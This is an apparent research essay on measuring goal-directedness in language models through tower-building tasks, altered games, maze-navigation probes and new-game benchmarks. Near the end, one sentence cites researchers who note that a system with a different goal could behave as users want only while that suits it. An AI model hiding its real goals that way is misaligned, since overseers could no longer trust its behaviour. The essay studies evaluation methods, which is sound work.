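R_model is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the average score from random actions, and R_full is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A GD of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than random actions. A negative GD means that it did worse than random actions, and a GD above 1 means that the experimenter underestimated its abilities. A weak player that uses all its abilities can therefore have a much higher GD than a strong player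 that doesn't.

Nobody can observe R_full directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from smaller tasks. In one of their main tasks, a model gets three to five blocks and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves that error, so a careful model measures each block several times.

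In a separate test, the same model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. A simulation then adds errors drawn from that record to the real block heights from the tower task and picks the two blocks that appear tallest. The average height of these simulated towers is R_full.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 centimetres tall. The best tower is 17 centimetres and a random one averages 15.3. If the simulated towers average 16.8 and the model's own towers average 16.2, then

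GD = (16.2 − 15.3) / (16.8 − 15.3) = 0.6.

The model loses some height because it can't measure perfectly, and some more because it doesn't measure as well as it can. Only the second loss lowers its goal-directedness (GD).

The other tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version the model only names the arrangement. In another it has to build the towers, while the program replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts a Wikipedia excerpt as a distraction.

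Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. The most common fault was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when finding the heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers from the rough figures.

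The results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o show how the measure differs from ordinary performance. Both models built a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was their only task. In the larger task they did no better than models with less building skill, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests a fairly stable trait. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

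### What a low score leaves open

The method assumes that a model can see how the small tasks combine into the large one. In three of the four tasks, the models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best. Without the hint, poor planning could have looked like low goal-directedness. The method also assumes that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model makes little effort on both, the researchers underestimate its ability, and its measured goal-directedness comes out too high.

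Even a correctly measured low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the goal. Companies may have trained their models to keep answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be putting brevity ahead of the tower. A slip also lowers the score as much as indifference does. If a model works out why a capture is a mistake in atomic chess and then plays it anyway, its GD falls because it failed to use an ability it has, but it may have chosen the move out of habit.

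Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions with a *devaluation* test, which Everitt and colleagues list among the methods used on people and animals. In a typical version, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then feed it until it wants no more. If it keeps pressing, they class the pressing as a habit. Changing a game's payoffs works in much the same way. But a rat that presses a lever out of habit still has goals, and so might a model that defects out of habit. The test gives evidence about one action, and concluding that the player has no goal would take much more evidence.

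### Applying the measure to one altered game

Misère tic-tac-toe, in which completing three in a row loses, is small enough to show how the measure would work. In this position X is to move:

```
1  X  X
O  O  6
O  X  9
```

If X takes cell 1, X completes the top row and loses at once. Taking cell 6 is safe at first, but O replies with 9, and X then has to take cell 1 and loses. X wins by taking cell 9, because O must then take either 1 or 6, and each completes a line for O. Under the ordinary rules, cell 1 would be the winning move.

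The experimenter would first test the component skills, asking the model whether taking each free cell would give X or O three in a row. These questions shouldn't mention winning or losing, because models in Alam's study did worse when questions about three in a row included those words. Two more questions would test whether the model can identify who loses and whether it can follow a short series of moves and report the result. A simulation would then play the position with the error rates from these tests, always with the goal of making O complete a line.

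Suppose this simulation finds cell 9 in 80% of trials, and a similar one playing for the usual goal finds cell 1 in 95%. The table shows the formula's results for both goals for four invented players with the same measured abilities.

| Player | Cell 1 | Cell 6 | Cell 9 | GD, stated goal | GD, usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays for the stated goal | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Only avoids completing a line | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 | −0.54 |
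| Tries to complete a line | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.61 | 0.92 |
| Moves at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |

A score near zero for both goals suggests that the model's abilities aren't affecting its choice of moves at all. A clearly negative score for the stated goal and a high score for the usual goal are much better evidence that the model is pursuing the wrong goal.

The row for the player that only avoids completing a line shows why the abilities have to be measured first. A model that couldn't look ahead would also divide its moves between 6 and 9. Its simulation would find cell 9 only 50% of the time, so those moves would give it a GD of 1 for the stated goal, because it would be playing as well as its abilities allow.

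A model that takes cell 1 could still be either recalling the move or searching for a way to reach the usual goal. Wrapping the board's edges would distinguish these explanations, because only a model that searches would complete the extra lines that wrapping creates.

### A language model looking for the exit

Arghal, Chen and colleagues warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (ICML 2026) that weak ability can look like a missing goal. A model may move away from the exit of a maze because it is wrong about where the exit is. They therefore examine the model's internal activity as well as its moves.

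The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, in square grids with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. They showed it everything partly because even leading models often retraced their steps when they saw only part of a grid, which made it hard to tell weak ability from weak goal-directedness. The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares wide and from entirely open to maze-like, and gave the model ten attempts at each.

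The share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest path fell with difficulty, from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Someone who saw only the mazes might have doubted that the model was trying to reach a particular place.

The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by a quarter turn, swapped rows with columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes couldn't make the grids harder, because they keep the walls equally dense and the shortest path equally long. None made a statistically significant difference to any measure of play. By contrast, the models in the chess study by Song and colleagues were much less consistent when the board was mirrored, and those in SokoBench did worse in vertical corridors. The models in the grid study may have handled such changes better because Arghal and colleagues wrote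 each square as exactly one token.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every attempt, so it could pursue an intermediate goal when the main one required it. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. It made few wasted moves overall, but three quarters of those led towards the key.

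In another grid, two equally short paths led to the exit, and one of them had a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. This suggests an attraction to keys, but the published table doesn't show how often the model chose that path without the key there, so it may have partly preferred the path itself. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and that the prompt didn't fully suppress this association. If so, the association changed the model's route but not its goal. A score based only on reaching the exit would have shown almost no sign of this effect.

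### Reading the model's map of the grid

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes on its internal activity from before it began to reason. For each square, a probe predicted whether it held the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. The better of two kinds of probe was right about 70% of the time. It was imprecise about walls, but on average it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their actual positions.

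Arghal and colleagues used the shortest paths on each reconstructed map to check whether a wrong move in the real grid would have been right on the model's map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

It is right to ask whether a failing player's errors fit a wrong map, but the answer is less firm than it sounds. With only four possible moves, some errors will fit by chance, and there is no published figure for how many. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed maps did, at about 87% against 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to requiring each map to show only one location each for the model and the goal. Agreement rose when they allowed up to ten candidate locations,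 but more candidates also make agreement easier to reach.

Other probes detected traces of a plan. Before the model reasoned, the best probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. After the model reasoned, the next move was easier to decode from its activity and the map was harder to decode, so the activity seemed to narrow towards the immediate choice.

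Altering that activity had little effect unless it was altered in every layer at once. So the evidence that the model uses these maps and plans is weaker than for the Sokoban network, where changing a plan reliably changed the route.

### A matched game with no familiar original

An experimenter can test for interference from recall without looking inside the model by comparing a variant of a well-known game with an equally hard game that doesn't resemble anything familiar. If the model plays the variant worse, habits from the original game are probably interfering. If it plays both equally badly, it probably lacks the general skill to play from written rules.

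A disguised version of the game is the closest match, because it keeps every line of play. Misère tic-tac-toe can become a game in which players take turns picking numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 loses. In this version of the position above, X holds 8, 11 and 12, O holds 9, 10 and 14, and the numbers 6, 7 and 13 are free. X loses at once by taking 7, since 7 + 11 + 12 = 30, and wins by taking 13. A model that takes cell 1 on the board but 13 in the number game has the skill to solve the problem but fails to apply it when the problem looks like tic-tac-toe.

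The comparison is better at detecting interference than at ruling it out. A familiar original can also help, because a player of atomic chess already knows how the knight moves, and unfamiliar wording can have a cost of its own. Roughly,

matched score − variant score = interference − help from the original − cost of the wording.

If the score is higher in the matched game, interference must be larger than the other two terms together. If the scores are equal, there may be no interference, or the terms may cancel out. Splitting the positions would help to check this, because interference should be strongest in prior-conflict positions and weakest where the old and new rules recommend the same move.

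No published study appears to have run this comparison on whole games. Malek and colleagues came close with their retold puzzles, which models solved more often than the familiar-looking versions. By the reasoning above, that result is firm evidence of interference.

### Unfamiliar games in 2025

Several benchmarks already measure how models play games they can't have seen, which is half of the comparison. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write rulebooks and programs for 1,000 two-player games. They removed games that crashed, never ended or lacked a competent opponent, and named the remaining 126 gg-bench.

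Each model received the rulebook, the current position and a list of legal moves, and played 30 games of each kind against a program that had learned by playing itself. The opponents were beatable, since stronger versions of the same programs won 91% of games against them. GPT-4o won 8.9% of its games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.5%. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini won 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%.

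The models of early 2025 lost most games that had no famous original, so memory of an original can't have misled them. Trouble with the movement rules can't explain these losses either, because the prompt included the legal moves. If such a model also played a chess variant badly, weak general skill could be enough to explain it.

A game with newly written rules can still have a familiar structure. In Isolation, one of the generated games, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, but can't claim a square next to one already claimed. A player wins by leaving the opponent without a move. Mathematicians know the same structure from Dawson's Chess, a pawn game from the 1930s. The first player can win by taking the middle square and then mirroring every reply. A model could recall that strategy without having seen Isolation.

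### Card games that nobody has played

Late 2026 models are much better at such games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that produces poker-style betting games from a random seed. In one of them, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, and some players may peek at an opponent's card between the two rounds of betting. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for every king. A habit of overvaluing kings could hurt a model's play here, so even a new game isn't free of old associations.

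Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated strength, at 0.72 chips per game above the average, though the next few were too close to rank with confidence. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest, at 2.56 chips per game below the average.

For 27 of the games, the researchers could calculate an *equilibrium*, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Against an opponent that played the equilibrium, five leading models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. In 99.1% of its decisions, GPT-6 Astra made a choice that did not measurably worsen its result. The hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how close the models come to perfect play in them.

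One experiment tested whether models use information they are given. Some models played against a program whose whole strategy was in the prompt. On five solved games, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as the best possible reply when they could read the strategy, and clearly worse when the researchers hid it. Llama 3.3 70B captured 53% of the available range in both cases, so seeing the strategy didn't improve its play. A measure like the one used by Everitt and colleagues would show whether Llama couldn't work out the best reply or could have and didn't.

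Shadarevian and colleagues note that a model can't have memorized the solution to a new game, but it can use general knowledge of strategy, as they intend it to. Good play in these games is therefore evidence of skill that transfers. If the same models play badly in a similarly sized variant of a familiar game, weak general skill is a less convincing explanation.

### Games without rules or a stated goal

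ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid, also leaves out the instructions. The player has to work out what the moves do and what counts as success by playing. Chollet (2026) introduced it in March and reported that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored below 1%.

In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of their play and found models that settled on a wrong idea of the game and couldn't abandon it. A model in that state can work steadily towards a goal that isn't the game's.

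By November 2026 the benchmark was essentially solved. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had found in September that Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels.

These scores depend heavily on what a model retains between moves. ARC Prize's standard set-up keeps only the notes the model writes, while another set-up also keeps its hidden reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 99.9% with both. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newest scores in the standard set-up are 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

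A low score can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored only 7.8% in the official test because the test discarded its reasoning after every action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning. Its play in the official test could easily have been mistaken for aimlessness, even though the model could find the goal and reach it. Tests on altered games should therefore report what a model retains between moves, as well as its reasoning effort.

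Leading models can now discover an unstated goal and plan towards it, so a general inability to take up new goals probably doesn't explain their mistakes in a variant. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether they can drop an old goal, because its games have no well-known original with a winning condition that competes with the new one.

### When good play misleads

Success in a variant can be as ambiguous as failure, because a model may recall recorded games and guides for the variant itself. An experimenter could check for this by changing the variant again without making it harder. In atomic chess, an explosion could spare the pieces diagonally next to the capture. Each capture would then empty at most six squares instead of ten, which should be no harder to calculate, but a model relying on remembered games would keep playing as if the diagonal pieces would be removed too.

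A model can also do well by obeying the rules one move at a time. In the misère position, a player that treats "don't complete a line" as a prohibition will never take cell 1, and it will win half the time without trying to win. Good play is not much evidence of a goal unless the position has at least two permitted moves with different consequences, like cells 6 and 9.

A player that looks ahead may still hold its goal only while the prompt states it. Everitt and colleagues measure how well a model pursues the goal it is given, and they point out that this measure leaves out any goals the model acquired in training. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with a different goal could still behave as its users want when doing so was useful to it.

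Persistence needs a separate test. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed at a certain height. The models that started again tended to have high goal-directedness scores, except for the Gemini models. In a game, an experimenter could block a model's route and see whether it finds another way to the same result, or let it fall behind and see whether it still plays to win. Reaching the same outcome by several different routes is better evidence of a goal than a high score on a single route.

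### Recall as an explanation of the drops

The best argument for recall is the kind of errors the models made. Weak skill should produce many kinds of mistakes, but some models gave exactly the answer the old rules required. When both names and payoffs changed in Rock-Paper-Scissors, Mistral Large lost every round, as someone playing the usual game correctly would have. In General Points, Llama mostly used the old face-card values to solve the card problems. Models also made fewer errors when the famous puzzles were retold, and added difficulty can't explain that.

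However, many of the drops have no such direction, or nobody has looked for one. GPT-5's illegal moves on scattered boards mostly failed to answer a check, and players were in check far more often on those boards. The largest drops in HardcoreLogic came from puzzles that needed more search, and the models of early 2025 lost most of the gg-bench games, which had no original to recall. More reasoning also improved play in several variants, often by a wide margin, as one would expect if the models had usable general skills and had been applying them carelessly.

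Even errors that follow the old rules, like those in atomic chess, may come from calculating under those rules. From such errors, we can often safely conclude that the old rules still guide the model's play, but not that it is repeating moves from its training text.

There is therefore good evidence that the familiar game interferes with play in particular tasks and models, but interference can't be assumed to explain every drop in performance. Late 2026 models could make it easier to distinguish interference from weak skill, because they already play some unfamiliar games nearly perfectly. If one of them played a disguised variant well but still blundered in the same positions on the familiar board, weak general skill would no longer explain the failure. To conclude that the model was also pursuing the old goal, an experimenter would need to see it work towards the old winning condition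 through unusual moves.
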